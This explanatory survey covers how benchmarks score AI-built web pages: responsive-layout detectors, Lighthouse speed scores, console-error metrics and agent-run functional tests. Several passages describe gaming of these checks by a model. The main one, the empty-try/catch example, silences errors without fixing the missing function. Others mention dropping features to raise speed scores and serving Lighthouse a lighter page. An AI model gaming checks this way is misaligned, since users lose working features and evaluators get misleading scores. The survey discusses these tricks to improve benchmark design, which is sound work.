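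The ReDeCheck tool opens the page in Firefox at widths from 320 to 1,400 pixels, in steps of 60, and at every breakpoint in the CSS. At each width it records which elements contain which and how they line up. If the records for two neighbouring widths differ, it keeps halving the interval between them until it finds the exact width where the layout changes. It then searches the records for five types of failure.

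| Failure | What the user may see | Sign in the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Element collision | A search box covers a button | Two elements overlap, but not at the next wider width |
| Element protrusion | Links spill out of their menu bar | An element no longer fits inside its container |
| Viewport protrusion | Headlines run off the screen | A visible element lies outside the body of the page |
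| Small-range layout | The page breaks at a few widths only | An arrangement lasts for about five pixels, with a different one on each side |
| Wrapping | The last button in a row drops to a new line | An element leaves a row that otherwise stays together |

Small-range failures often come from a mistake in the media queries. If one set of rules applies up to 768 pixels and another from 768 pixels, both are active at exactly 768. On one live site, the menu covered the company's logo at a single width. A benchmark that tests one phone and one desktop size will usually miss such a fault, even though many iPads are 768 pixels wide when held upright.

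Walsh and colleagues ran ReDeCheck on 25 randomly selected live pages and the page they used as their main example. It found 33 distinct failures on 16 of the 26 pages. Manual checks at the preset widths of five popular tools found 66% to 81% of these failures. Nobody measured how many failures ReDeCheck missed.

The tool produced 328 reports, of which 197 pointed to real failures and 48 were false alarms. The other 83 described collisions or protrusions that exist in the DOM but are invisible, for instance because the overlapping edges are transparent. The figure of 197 overstates the tool's accuracy, since 147 of those reports concerned a single fault in one grid of icons. Without them, only 50 of the remaining 181 reports pointed to real failures. This is tolerable for a developer, because many reports concern the same widths and it takes about four looks at a page to find each real failure.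 But a benchmark that subtracted points for every report would mostly penalize pages for things users never see.

One of the real failures closely resembles the clipped planner. On the site PDFescape, a block of navigation links no longer fitted beside the logo, and "overflow: hidden" made the links invisible and impossible to click. ReDeCheck caught this, so it should catch the missing Sunday too. But the same CSS rule explains many of the protrusions that had no visible effect. The measurements look alike whether or not anyone needed the hidden part.

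For AI-built pages, it is also less safe to assume that a permanent overlap is intentional or that a developer will notice it, because often no one has looked at the page before the test.

### What goes wrong on AI-built pages

The best figures on AI-built pages come from *Does It Render Everywhere?* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). They had eight tools copy 60 existing web pages from screenshots, then opened the copies on two phones and in several desktop browsers. Two annotators compared each result with the page in Chrome on Windows. Of the 203 copies in the main analysis, 68% failed in at least one environment, compared with 40% of 60 pages written by people.

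Failure rates varied widely. The commercial tool v0 failed on 26% of its pages, while GPT-5.1, prompted directly, failed on all 43. Without those 43 pages, the overall rate drops to 60%. The models are no longer current. They also worked from screenshots, which show a page at only one width, so the rate may be different when a model works from a description. The choice of originals is unlikely to explain the gap between AI and human pages, because the human pages came from a collection whose AI copies failed even more often, at 78%.

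Only 1% of the AI-built pages failed solely because of the browser, while 67.5% failed solely because of the device. A benchmark with limited resources should therefore add more screen widths before it adds more browsers.

The next table shows the share of failing comparisons that had each main symptom. A comparison can have more than one symptom. The last column follows from how the *WebCoderBench* test works.

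| Symptom on the other device | Share | Would the overflow test notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole page shrunk until the text is too small | 42.1% | No |
| Content runs past an edge or is clipped | 23.1% | Only if the page scrolls sideways |
| Page opens at the wrong scale | 23.1% | Sometimes |
| Large blank gap at the bottom | 13.8% | No |
| Stretched images | 10.8% | No |
| Overlapping elements | 5.5% | No |
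| Missing elements | 2.1% | No |

The most common cause was a missing or misused viewport tag, on 64 of the 139 failing pages. Rows that couldn't wrap affected 41 pages and fixed dimensions affected 27, with some pages having several faults. Yet 97.5% of the pages contained code for responsive layouts, so a check that only searched for such code would have passed nearly all of them.

Pages that scored well for appearance could still fail at other screen sizes. A judge model gave GPT-5.1's directly prompted pages 8.6 out of 15 for quality, above the average of 7.9, but all of them failed. The pages from v0 scored 6.9 and failed least often.

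On a held-out set of 408 comparisons from 51 pages, ReDeCheck found 66% of the incompatible cases, and only 34% of its alarms were correct. One likely reason for these poor results is that Walsh and colleagues designed it around a desktop browser, where a missing viewport tag has no effect. Guo and colleagues built a detector, XCompat, which checks the viewport settings first and then looks for overflow, blank areas, overlaps, distorted images and elements that have disappeared. It found 89% of the cases, 92% of its alarms were correct, and it took about an eighth of a second per comparison.

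This shows that a script can find faults well when its makers know which ones to expect. XCompat might not do as well elsewhere, because its makers set its thresholds on other pages from the same eight tools. They also removed layouts that rely on interactive parts such as collapsible menus. Phone layouts often hide the menu behind a button, and a detector that looks for missing elements could easily mistake this for a fault.

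Language models performed nearly as well as XCompat when given the DOM. On F1, which combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that are correct, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored about 0.85, against 0.90 for XCompat. Adding screenshots lowered their scores to 0.78 and 0.73. Guo and colleagues suspect the screenshots drew the models' attention to harmless differences.

### Benchmarks that use several widths

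That result matters because several benchmarks use a judge model to assess from screenshots whether a page works on different screen sizes. *Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) has 100 static-page tasks, each with pictures of the desired page on a desktop, a tablet and a phone. A judge compares the model's page with each picture, part by part, and the benchmark averages the scores. A page that matches perfectly on the desktop and tablet but not at all on the phone would still get two-thirds of the marks. Reporting the lowest of the three scores next to the average would reveal the failure on the phone.

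*OpenSkillEval* (2026), an evaluation of add-on skills for AI agents, has no target pictures to compare pages with. Its judge scores phone and tablet screenshots from 1 to 5 on criteria such as no overflow, readable text, accessible navigation and touch targets of at least 44 pixels. Estimating 44 pixels by eye makes little sense when the browser can report the exact size of every button. The description of a score of 3 also mentions the viewport tag, which doesn't appear in a screenshot.

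*RefCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build pages from visual references, divides the work better. A Playwright script scrolls, clicks and types on each page and takes screenshots, while a fixed set of measurements covers responsive behaviour and other properties. The judge receives both the screenshots and the measurements, so it no longer has to guess the measurements, though it still decides how much they matter.

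### When the layout fits but doesn't suit the task

Even perfect measurements don't determine what the phone version should be like. *Vision2Web* can supply a picture of the correct page because its tasks are copies of existing sites, but someone who asks for a recipe planner supplies no such picture. On a phone, the planner could stack all seven days in one long column, or show one day at a time and let the user swipe to the next. The column is better for planning a week, while the single-day view is better for someone who is already cooking. Both layouts can fit a screen 320 pixels wide with large buttons and no overlapping elements.

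The order of the content is a similar choice. A planner that puts the shopping list below all seven days can pass every test in this section, but a person in a supermarket has to scroll past the whole week to see what to buy. Whether that is a serious flaw depends on how people use the planner, and the two cooks who disagreed about the photographs could disagree about this too.

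## What do a speed score and an error log say about a page?

Lighthouse scores how quickly a page loads, and the browser's console logs many of the errors that occur during loading. A benchmark can easily collect both for thousands of pages. But the speed score mostly reflects how much work a page gives the browser, so a page that does very little can score well. A page can also be broken without logging any errors.

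### Five measurements

The Lighthouse performance score combines five metrics:

| Metric | What it measures | Example in the recipe planner | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contentful paint | Time until the first text or image appears | The heading shows up | 10% |
| Speed index | How quickly the visible part of the page fills in | Heading, then cards, then photographs | 10% |
| Largest contentful paint | Time until the largest image or block of text appears | The big photograph of lentil soup | 25% |
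| Total blocking time | How long scripts keep the browser from responding while the page loads | Code builds the seven day cards | 30% |
| Cumulative layout shift | How much the content jumps around | A late photograph pushes the buttons down | 25% |

Google's *How Lighthouse calculates your overall Performance score* lists these weights for Lighthouse 10, and according to DebugBear, which sells speed-monitoring tools, Lighthouse 13 still uses them.

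A browser runs a page's JavaScript one task at a time, so a tap has to wait until the current task ends. Google's *Total Blocking Time* adds up the part of each task beyond 50 milliseconds, from the first paint until the page becomes interactive. Tasks of 40, 90 and 250 milliseconds add 0, 40 and 200, for a total of 240. If a developer splits the longest task into five tasks of 50 milliseconds, the total drops to 40, although the browser does the same amount of work. The lower total is reasonable because the browser can now respond to a tap between the shorter tasks.

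Layout shift has no unit. A shift counts for more when it affects a larger part of the screen and moves the content further.

### From seconds to points

Lighthouse first scores each metric from 0 to 100, using a curve based on real websites in the HTTP Archive, a project that regularly tests millions of pages. A page that beats 75% of real pages on a metric (the 25th percentile) gets 50 points, and one that beats 92% (the 8th percentile) gets 90.

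For largest contentful paint, Unlighthouse's *Lighthouse Score Calculator* puts these two points at 4.0 and 2.5 seconds. They fix the whole curve, which is log-normal:

score = 100 × Φ(1.28 × ln(4.0 / t) / ln(4.0 / 2.5))

Here t is the time in seconds, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The formula gives these scores:

| Largest contentful paint | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 100 |
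| 2 seconds | 97 |
| 2.5 seconds | 90 |
| 3 seconds | 78 |
| 4 seconds | 50 |
| 6 seconds | 13 |

Going from 4 seconds to 3 raises the score by 28 points, but going from 2 seconds to 1 raises it by only 3 points. Google says that raising a score from 99 to 100 takes about as much improvement as raising it from 90 to 94.

The overall score is the weighted average of the metric scores. Suppose the green planner gets 95 for first paint, 90 for speed index, 50 for its large photograph, 100 for blocking time and 80 for layout shift. Its performance score is 9.5 + 9 + 12.5 + 30 + 20, or 81. If compressing the photograph raises that metric from 50 to 90, the overall score rises to 91 and the page moves from Google's orange band (50 to 89, "needs improvement") into the green band.

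Tune The Web's *What do Lighthouse Scores look like across the web?* describes an older data set in which only 10% of real websites scored above 80. A planner that a model writes as a single file usually has no advertising, tracking scripts or distant database, so it is much lighter than the pages the scale was made for. Many such pages probably score near the top, where the curve is flat and a difference of a few points means little.

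### How much the score varies

Heričko, Šumak and Brdnik tested ten popular websites in July 2021 for *Towards Representative Web Performance Measurements with Google Lighthouse*, with up to 100 consecutive runs on each. A site's best and worst scores differed by 4 to 23 points, depending on the site, and five of the ten sites had scores in two different colour bands. The software company Zendesk's site scored 75 in a single run, but its median over 100 runs was 87.

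Most runs were closer to the typical value than that, since the standard deviation never exceeded 4.2 points. Heričko and colleagues recommend taking the median of five runs, which Google's *Lighthouse Variability* describes as twice as stable as a single run. Yet five of the eight earlier studies they reviewed had run Lighthouse only once.

These were live sites, whose advertisements, servers and network connections change from minute to minute. A benchmark can remove much of this variation by serving the pages from its own machine, as Liu and colleagues do in *WebCoderBench*. Hulce (2019), in *Lighthouse Variance One-Pager*, says to expect scores to vary by about 3 points either way after proper precautions. But a page that loads photographs or fonts from other sites still depends on the network.

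Speed scores also depend on the testing machine. Hulce reports that a shortage of computing resources changed one metric by almost 300%. Running many tests at once would save time on a benchmark with thousands of pages, but Google warns that parallel runs on one machine usually distort the results. Lighthouse can simulate a slow connection by calculating how long the recorded network activity would have taken on it. This removes most of the variation caused by the local network, but only part of that caused by the machine.

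Google also suggests running Lighthouse up to five times until the page passes. This is fine for a developer who wants a warning when a site becomes slower. In a benchmark, though, a page with erratic scores could pass because of one unusually good run.

A page's speed score also depends on the version of Lighthouse. When version 6 introduced new metrics and scoring curves, about half of sites lost at least five points without changing anything, according to Google's *What's New in Lighthouse 6.0*. Benchmark makers should therefore stick to one version, or retest old pages whenever they upgrade.

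### A test load and a real visit

A more stable score can still be a poor estimate of what users experience. Lighthouse loads the page once, on one device and one connection, without any user interaction, whereas data from real visits cover many devices and connections and include scrolling, tapping and repeat visits.

Google's *Why lab and field data can be different* gives an example in which the largest element took 3.0 seconds to appear in a laboratory test, while three-quarters of real users saw it within 1.8 seconds. One common reason is that returning visitors already have some of the files stored in their browser, while a laboratory test usually starts with none.

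Lighthouse can also miss problems that users notice. It counts layout shifts only while the page loads and only in the part visible at the start, so it misses a photograph on Thursday's card that pushes the text down when the user scrolls to it. Blocking time also leaves out what happens later. If the shopping list takes two seconds to calculate after a tap, the planner freezes for two seconds and its score stays the same. Blocking time also excludes the 300 milliseconds that browsers wait after every tap, in case a second one follows, on pages that aren't set up for phones. This matters for AI-built pages because many of those that Guo and colleagues tested lacked a proper viewport tag.

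*My Challenge to the Web Performance Community* (2021), by the Google engineer Walton, reports that almost half of all pages with a perfect Lighthouse score missed at least one of Google's recommended Core Web Vitals thresholds on real visits. These thresholds cover loading, responsiveness and layout shift. Many pages that met every threshold also had very poor Lighthouse scores. However, many of the pages with perfect scores missed only narrowly, and Walton describes the overall correlation between Lighthouse scores and results from real visits as strong and positive.

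The strength of that correlation is uncertain. Kadlec (2021), a web performance specialist, had pointed to an earlier analysis of HTTP Archive data that found only weak to medium correlations with the individual metrics, and a slightly negative one for responsiveness. Both analyses could be right, because a combined score can predict whether a page passes overall better than it predicts any single metric. Google has since replaced the responsiveness measure, so neither result fully describes the current measure.

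Pages that a model builds for a benchmark normally have no real visitors, so nobody can check their speed scores in this way. The scores are best for finding large differences between pages tested under identical conditions, such as 45 and 95.

### Why a page that does little scores well

All five metrics measure costs. The photographs on the green planner take time to download, and the code for dragging a recipe from Tuesday to Wednesday takes time to run. Lighthouse counts that time, but it has no metric for whether the photographs help someone choose a dinner or whether dragging saves effort. A developer who deletes both features will usually raise the score and should almost never lower it. At the extreme, the blank page with one black heading can score 100. (A page can also recognise Lighthouse and send it a lighter version, but that is cheating rather than a flaw in the metrics.)

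Liu and colleagues tested two agents, Manus and MiniMax Agent, and attribute their low speed scores to more complex pages that load more material from the internet. A comparison of MiniMax Agent with MiniMax-M2, the model it is based on, supports this explanation. The agent scored 0.12 standard deviations below the average for speed, while the model scored 0.04 above it.

The other results fit this explanation less well. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Codex, all working without an agent, had lower speed scores than either agent. GPT-4o was also the worst at including the functions that users asked for, so extra features probably don't explain its slow pages. GPT-5 High was the best at including them and still scored above average on speed. Pages with more features probably lose some points, but a competent model can apparently make up for it. The agents built pages for only 165 of the 1,572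 requests, which makes small differences less certain.

A benchmark can reduce this bias by comparing speed only between pages that offer the same functions, or by giving full marks to every page that loads within, say, 2.5 seconds. The second option is simpler and also removes the incentive to drop a useful photograph to save a fifth of a second that nobody would notice.

### Can models repair slow pages?

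Lighthouse also lists the problems behind a score, such as oversized scripts, and a model can try to fix them. In *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Automated DOM-Level Resolution of Web Performance*, Peters, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2026) tested this on the homepages of 15 popular websites. The pages' Lighthouse scores ranged from 12 to 90 and averaged about 45.

The researchers downloaded the HTML of each page and cut it into pieces of at most 15,000 tokens. They gave each piece to a model together with the Lighthouse findings and told the model to fix the problems without changing what the scripts did. They then put the pieces back together and ran Lighthouse again. Nine models from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each made one attempt per page.

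The outcome measure was the share of pages with a given problem. If 9 of the 15 pages had a problem before the repair and 6 had it afterwards, the change was −33%. The researchers sorted 67 such problems into seven types.

| Type of problem | Models that reduced it (of 9) | Best change | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-engine and accessibility markup | 9 | −100% | −100% |
| Network use | 9 | −65% | −14% |
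| Initial loading | 8 | −64% | +25% |
| Running of scripts | 8 | −89% | +59% |
| Size and use of files | 8 | −55% | +4% |
| Interactivity | 7 | −65% | +8% |
| Visual stability | 4 | −39% | +38% |

Every model cleared all the markup problems, but many of these checks, like the one for alternative text, only test whether something is present.

Five of the nine models made visual stability worse. Peters and colleagues inspected the pages and found duplicated files and scripts, renamed classes that no longer matched the CSS, and missing scripts that the page needed to display properly. These poor results aren't surprising. The models received the HTML in fragments and never the finished page, so they had little chance of detecting that a small edit would move a button.

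GPT-4o-mini also made pages slower to load and run, partly by duplicating the code for drawings. The more successful models made simple changes, such as adding the attributes "defer" and "async", which let the browser download a script while it loads the rest of the page.

There is reason for some caution about the gains. The measure records whether a problem exists but not how bad it is, so a page that improves from 8 seconds to 5 may show no change. With 15 pages and one attempt each, small changes could easily be due to chance, especially since speed measurements vary between runs. Peters and colleagues didn't test whether the pages still worked. A model can reduce the time spent running scripts by deleting one, so some of the improvement could have come from lost functions.

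### Four kinds of failure

Speed only matters once there is a page to load. "The page had errors" can refer to several quite different events:

| Failure | Example in the recipe planner | How serious it is |
|---|---|---|
| Failed build | The code imports a library that doesn't exist | Usually total, since there is no page to open |
| Blank page | The code crashes before it draws the first card | Total for the user |
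| Failed request | A photograph or the file of recipes doesn't arrive | From trivial to total |
| Console error | The browser logs an exception or another error message | From trivial to total |

A build turns a project's source code into files that a browser can run. Pages written as plain HTML don't need one, but most React projects do. A failed build is easy to detect because the build program stops and reports an error, and some benchmarks require a successful build before they evaluate a page further. But some projects check that every variable holds the right type of data before building, and a small inconsistency can then stop the build of a page that would have worked.

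A page can build successfully and still be blank in the browser. In React, an uncaught exception during rendering can remove the whole interface, so a recipe app may show only a white screen because one recipe has no title. A script can look for visible text and controls after the page loads, but it should also check a screenshot, because many games draw everything on a single canvas element, which leaves the DOM nearly empty even when the screen is full.

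Blank pages can also drop out of a benchmark's results. Liu and colleagues exclude pages that Lighthouse can't score, for instance because they time out or fail to render. They excluded 13 of Qwen3-Coder-Plus's 1,572 pages, 77 of GPT-4o's, and 10 of Manus's 165. They argue that counting these pages as zeros would distort the averages and that the number of excluded pages doesn't differ greatly between models. But GPT-4o had about six times as many as Qwen3-Coder-Plus, and none of them lowered its average speed score. Publishing the share of unscorable pages next to the average would show readers these failures.

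Failed requests vary the most in their effects. Hardly anyone notices a missing browser-tab icon, a missing photograph leaves a gap, and a missing recipe file makes the planner useless. *WebCoderBench* has a separate metric for resources that don't load, based on their share of the total, so a missing stylesheet that ruins the layout counts the same as one missing picture.

### Harmless errors and silent failures

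The console log also contains noise. Browsers log a missing tab icon as an error. During development, React uses the same error level for advice to programmers, such as a reminder to give each list item its own key. Test conditions can also cause errors. For example, if the testing machine has no internet access, every photograph hosted on another site produces an error that an ordinary user would never encounter.

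The number of messages is also a poor guide. One mistake in an animation that redraws 60 times a second can log 60 errors a second, so the total depends on how long the script waits before it counts. Grouping identical messages solves this, but someone still has to decide which ones matter.

Silent failures are harder to deal with. If the model draws the green planner's "Shopping list" button but never connects it to any code, pressing it does nothing, and the browser logs no error. The browser also logs no error if a planner doubles the number of servings but not the lentils, because the code still runs without crashing.

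Other errors appear only when someone uses the page. *WebCoderBench* counts errors by loading the page in an automated browser, so it doesn't record a crash that happens when a button is pressed. Collecting the log while another script operates the page would record that crash, but not the unconnected button or the wrong quantity of lentils.

### Errors per thousand lines

*WebCoderBench* turns the number of console errors into a score by relating it to the length of the code:

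score = max(0, 100 − 20 × errors per 1,000 lines)

Two planners that each log two errors can get different scores. One with 400 lines of code has 5 errors per 1,000 lines and scores 100 − 100 = 0. One with 2,000 lines has 1 error per 1,000 lines and scores 100 − 20 = 80.

| Errors | Lines of code | Errors per 1,000 lines | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2 | 60 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1 | 80 |
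| 2 | 4,000 | 0.5 | 90 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 | 80 |

Dividing the number of errors by the length of the code doesn't measure how much those errors affect the user. If the same two errors prevent both planners from saving, both users lose their recipes, but the second planner gets 80 points because it has more code. The case for dividing by length is that a longer program has more places where something can go wrong, and programmers often use the density of errors to compare the quality of code.

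Length also depends on formatting. A tool can reformat the 2,000-line planner into 20 lines without changing what it does, and its score would fall from 80 to 0. Repetitive code lowers the penalty for each error, because a model that writes out each day's card separately produces more lines than one that reuses a single card.

GPT-4o had the lowest average on this metric. Because the score combines the number of errors with the length of the code, it's impossible to tell from the average alone whether GPT-4o's pages had more errors or shorter code. Publishing the raw number of distinct errors would settle the question.

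### An empty log without a repair

The white planner loses its recipes when the user reloads. Suppose the reason is that the page calls a function named restorePlan as it loads, but the model never wrote that function. The browser logs an error. The model could write the missing function, or it could do this:

```
try {
  restorePlan();
} catch (error) {
}
```

The browser runs the line after "try". If the line fails, the browser moves to the part after "catch", which is empty, and continues. The log no longer shows an error, although the recipes are still missing. On a 400-line planner with two errors, wrapping both this way raises the score from 0 to 100.

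An uncaught exception can stop the rest of the script, so even this empty handler might keep the buttons that come later in the code working. A proper handler would also tell the user that the planner couldn't restore the saved week.

*WebCoderBench* also measures error handling. The metric picks out functions that seem to need protection, partly by their names, and checks them for structures such as "try" and "catch". An empty "catch" would probably satisfy it. GPT-4o, which did worst on console errors, had the highest average on this metric, and GPT-5 High had the lowest. As with the overflow test, simple pages may have an advantage.

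Tools that inspect code can flag an empty "catch" block, but a model can pass this check by adding a line that does nothing useful. A more reliable test would cause the failure on purpose. For example, a script could block the browser's storage, add lentil soup to Tuesday in the meal planner and check whether the planner warns the user that it can't save.

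## How can functional tests run on pages that are all built differently?

To put lentil soup on Tuesday, a script has to find the button that adds a recipe. If it searches for a button labeled "Add", the test passes on the green planner but fails on the white one, where the button is labeled "New recipe". Both pages do what the user asked. A failed test can therefore mean that the feature is broken or that the script didn't find the button.

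The pages can differ in how they work as well as in their wording. One page shows the recipe form from the start, another opens it in a pop-up after a click on a plus sign, and a third lets the user drag recipes from a list onto a day. A script that accepts "Add", "New" and "Create" would work on some of these pages, but it might also press "Add to favourites" and report that nothing appeared under Tuesday. Developers who test their own site rarely have this problem, because they know how the site works and can update the script when it changes. But a benchmark has to run the same test on pages that nobody has seen before.

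A functional test can fail a feature that works (a false failure) or pass one that doesn't (a false pass).

### Fixing the names in the request

The simplest solution is to tell every model what to call things. An id is a name in the HTML that identifies one element, and a request can specify the ids for Tuesday's text field, button and list of meals. The test then needs only four lines:

```
await page.type("#tuesday-recipe", "Lentil soup");
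await page.click("#tuesday-add");
const meals = await page.$eval("#tuesday-meals", e => e.textContent);
expect(meals).toContain("Lentil soup");
```

It no longer matters whether the button says "Add" or "New recipe".

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FrontendBench*, use this method for 148 tasks, such as a to-do list or a demonstration of bubble sort. For each task, they had a language model write a page, then derived a detailed request and a matching test from it. The requests specify the ids or classes of the important elements and some of their styles. Puppeteer, a tool similar to Playwright, then operates each new page. A page scores 1 if it passes every test for its task and 0 otherwise. Most of the tasks (90) are simple pages with basic interaction, and only 9 combine a complex page with complex interaction.

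People scored the same pages by hand. When their scores differed from the script's, experts looked for the cause, corrected ambiguous requests or unsuitable tests, and repeated the process. After these revisions, scripts and people agreed on an average of 90.54% of pages across four models. Agreement may be lower for new models, because the researchers revised the tests until agreement was high.

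If the human verdicts are correct, the published rates are enough to work out how many pages the scripts wrongly failed and how many they wrongly passed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro's pages, for example, scripts and people disagreed 18 times, and people passed 14 more pages than the scripts did, so the scripts must have wrongly failed 16 pages and wrongly passed 2.

| Model | Pages the scripts passed (of 148) | Pages people passed | False failures | False passes |
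|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 123 | 124 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 111 | 100 | 2 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | 118 | 16 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99 | 101 | 7 | 5 |

The scripts rank DeepSeek-R1 second, while people rank it last. But according to the paper's text, people passed more of DeepSeek-R1's pages than the scripts did, which contradicts the table. If the model's two figures are swapped, scripts and people rank all four models in the same order. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost almost a tenth of its marks whether or not they are swapped. Some of the false passes may also be pages that worked but looked wrong, since people required a page to look right too.

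The main drawback of fixed names is that they make the test less realistic, since someone who types "build a recipe planner" doesn't supply a list of ids. A benchmark that uses them mostly measures how well a model follows a specification. It also doesn't measure whether a user would find a button, because the script finds "tuesday-add" even if that button shows a meaningless symbol at the bottom of the page.

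### Twenty tasks in a row

*Web-Bench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) runs scripts on larger projects. It has 50 projects of 20 tasks each, and every task builds on the code from earlier tasks. In one project, the model first creates a floor and a snake for a 3D game, and later adds a fence, candy and portals. Engineers with 5 to 10 years of experience designed the projects, each of which takes a senior engineer 4 to 8 hours. A project has 72.4 Playwright tests on average. As in *FrontendBench*, the tests depend on an agreed structure, such as a main element that the first task creates and the second one uses.

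The evaluation stops when the model fails a task. A model that completes five of the 20 tasks and fails the sixth on its first attempt scores 25%, even if it could have done the other fourteen. A second measure lets the model retry each task once, with the error message. The best first-attempt score in April 2025 was 25.1%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced.

Stopping is reasonable because later tasks depend on earlier ones, but it increases the effect of any mistake in the tests. Suppose 2% of the tasks, spread at random, have a test that rejects correct work. A flawless model would complete an average of 16.3 of the 20 tasks in each project and score 81%. It would lose 18 tasks if the faulty test were for the third task, but only one if it were for the last. Xu and colleagues therefore check each project for ambiguous descriptions and for tests that are too strict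 or too loose.

Such scripts operate the finished page, so they can test code written with different frameworks. Four of the projects have the same tasks but use different frameworks. In the best of five runs, with retries allowed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 65% of the tasks in React and 25% in Svelte. But there is only one project per framework, so a single early failure could account for much of the gap.

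### Giving the test list to a browser agent

A browser agent is a model that operates a web page by clicking, typing and reading the screen. If it is told to add lentil soup to Tuesday, it can work out that "New recipe" is probably the right button, so the request to build the page doesn't need to specify names for the page's elements.

*WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which an agent tests AI-built websites. It has 101 website requests, according to *WebGen-R1* (2026), a study that uses it to evaluate a newly trained model. GPT-4o wrote test cases for each function in the requests, and people filtered and corrected them, leaving 647, or about six per site. Each test case gives an action and the expected result. The agent performs the action and decides whether the result matches.

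The best combination of model and coding agent, DeepSeek-R1 in Bolt.diy, passed only 27.8% of the tests. Lu and colleagues then trained a smaller model on examples of website building, which passed 38.2%. These results are from 2025 and are weak evidence of how current models perform.

*Asuka-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark, describes this kind of evaluation as more flexible and human-like. AI developers have adopted it too. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the language model of that name, describes an agent that works through a checklist derived from each task. The report argues that fixed test suites are insufficient because many bugs appear only when a user clicks a button or resizes the window. This seems only partly right, since a script can also click buttons and resize windows. However, a fixed script can't adapt to a page its author didn't foresee.

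When an agent runs the tests, the quality of the test list matters even more, because nobody has adapted the list to a particular page. For *JoyFrontBench* (2026), two reviewers independently checked each of the 2,596 criteria, which cover 100 problems. Each criterion had to follow unambiguously from the specification, and it couldn't combine requirements that might fail separately. Each step of the test also had to produce something observable. Under these rules, "the user can add and delete recipes" would become two criteria, and "recipes survive a reload" would be removed unless the specification mentioned saving.

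### A perfect page with an imperfect tester

An agent can also fail to open a menu or misread a screen, and the page then loses marks for a feature that works. Suppose a recipe planner has 20 working features and the agent wrongly fails 15% of working features. On average, the planner passes 17 tests and scores 85%. If the errors are independent, its chance of passing all 20 is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. A benchmark that gives credit only when every test passes would therefore give flawless pages of this size an average score of about 4%.

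False passes complicate matters. If *w* is the share of features that work, *f* the rate of false failures among them, and *p* the rate of false passes among the rest, then on average

measured score = w × (1 − f) + (1 − w) × p

| Features that work | Measured, with 15% false failures and no false passes | Measured, with 15% false failures and 10% false passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 85% |
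| 80% | 68% | 70% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 10% |

If these rates are the same for every page, the better page still gets the higher score on average, but the gap shrinks. In the last column, a true difference of 20 points between the first two rows becomes 15, so the benchmark needs more tests to detect it.

An agent's error rates probably vary from page to page. Suppose an agent is bad at dragging and wrongly fails 25% of the working features on an elaborate planner, but only 5% on a plain one made of forms. If everything on the elaborate planner works, it scores 75%. If a fifth of the plain planner's features are broken, it still scores 76% (0.80 × 0.95). Tests run by such an agent would reward models for building pages that are easy for agents to use.

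If the errors are independent, running each test twice and accepting either pass would cut false failures from 15% to about 2%, but raise false passes from 10% to 19%. A second run won't help if the agent failed because it can't drag at all.

### Reading the code or using the page

In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured how often evaluators make these mistakes. Most of their work concerns human preferences, but they also built WebDevJudge-Unit, a separate dataset of 502 small tasks on pages made for 105 requests. One task is to click the "Market" tab and see a list of cryptocurrencies. Annotators tried every task and found that 279 were possible and 223 were not.

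Two language models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, judged each task by reading the code. UI-TARS-1.5, a browser agent from ByteDance, tried to carry out the task. The error counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Evaluator | Evidence | False failures (of 279 possible tasks) | False passes (of 223 impossible tasks) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Using the page | 83 (30%) | 42 (19%) | 75.1% |
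| GPT-4.1 | Reading the code | 28 (10%) | 97 (43%) | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Reading the code | 18 (6%) | 114 (51%) | 73.7% |

UI-TARS-1.5 and GPT-4.1 were right equally often, but they made opposite mistakes. GPT-4.1 reads the code without running it, so it can find a button and a function called addRecipe and conclude that adding a recipe works, even if the function crashes. UI-TARS-1.5, the agent, would notice the crash, but it marks working features as failed when it can't work out how to reach them. On average, UI-TARS-1.5 would give a fully working page 70% and a page where nothing works 19%, while GPT-4.1 would give them 90% and 43%. All three evaluators were clearly more accurate than a rule of passing everything, which would be right 56% of the time, but they still got about a quarter of their verdicts wrong.

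Most of the impossible tasks involved real defects in the page, either controls that did nothing (35.9%) or controls that were missing (30.9%). But about 8.5% were impossible because the test itself was faulty, with a task that made no sense, was too specific, or tested something the page didn't need. In one, the task was to scroll up through a chat, and the expected result was "The user is logged out". A good page fails a test like that, and a benchmark without human review would count the failure against the model.

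Agents don't entirely solve the problem of names either, and can make the same mistake as the script that looks for "Add". In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the page was supposed to have a row of stars for grading "Demonstration", but had one for "Presentation" that served the same purpose. A person accepted it, but a language model and an agent both rejected it, despite instructions to accept equivalent features.

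Accepting a feature if either the agent or the code reader passes it reduces false failures but increases false passes. When Li and colleagues used this rule for the interactive parts of their evaluation, agreement with human preferences rose by only 1.2 or 1.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

### Checking the agent

The agent in that experiment is from 2025, and newer ones appear to make fewer mistakes. For *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which models extend existing web applications, engineers labeled 300 of the browser agent's test runs as passed, partly passed or failed. They agreed with the agent's verdict in 95.0% of the 261 runs they could judge from its screenshots and recorded actions, but in only 38.5% of the 39 runs that required inspecting the live page. Overall agreement was about 88%.

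The 95% agreement may be too high because the engineers saw only what the agent had recorded. If the agent never opened the planner's menu, its screenshots don't show the shopping list inside it, and an engineer may wrongly agree that the list is missing. The 39 other runs were probably harder than average, so their low agreement doesn't apply to the rest. A better check would have people try a random sample of the pages themselves without seeing what the agent did.

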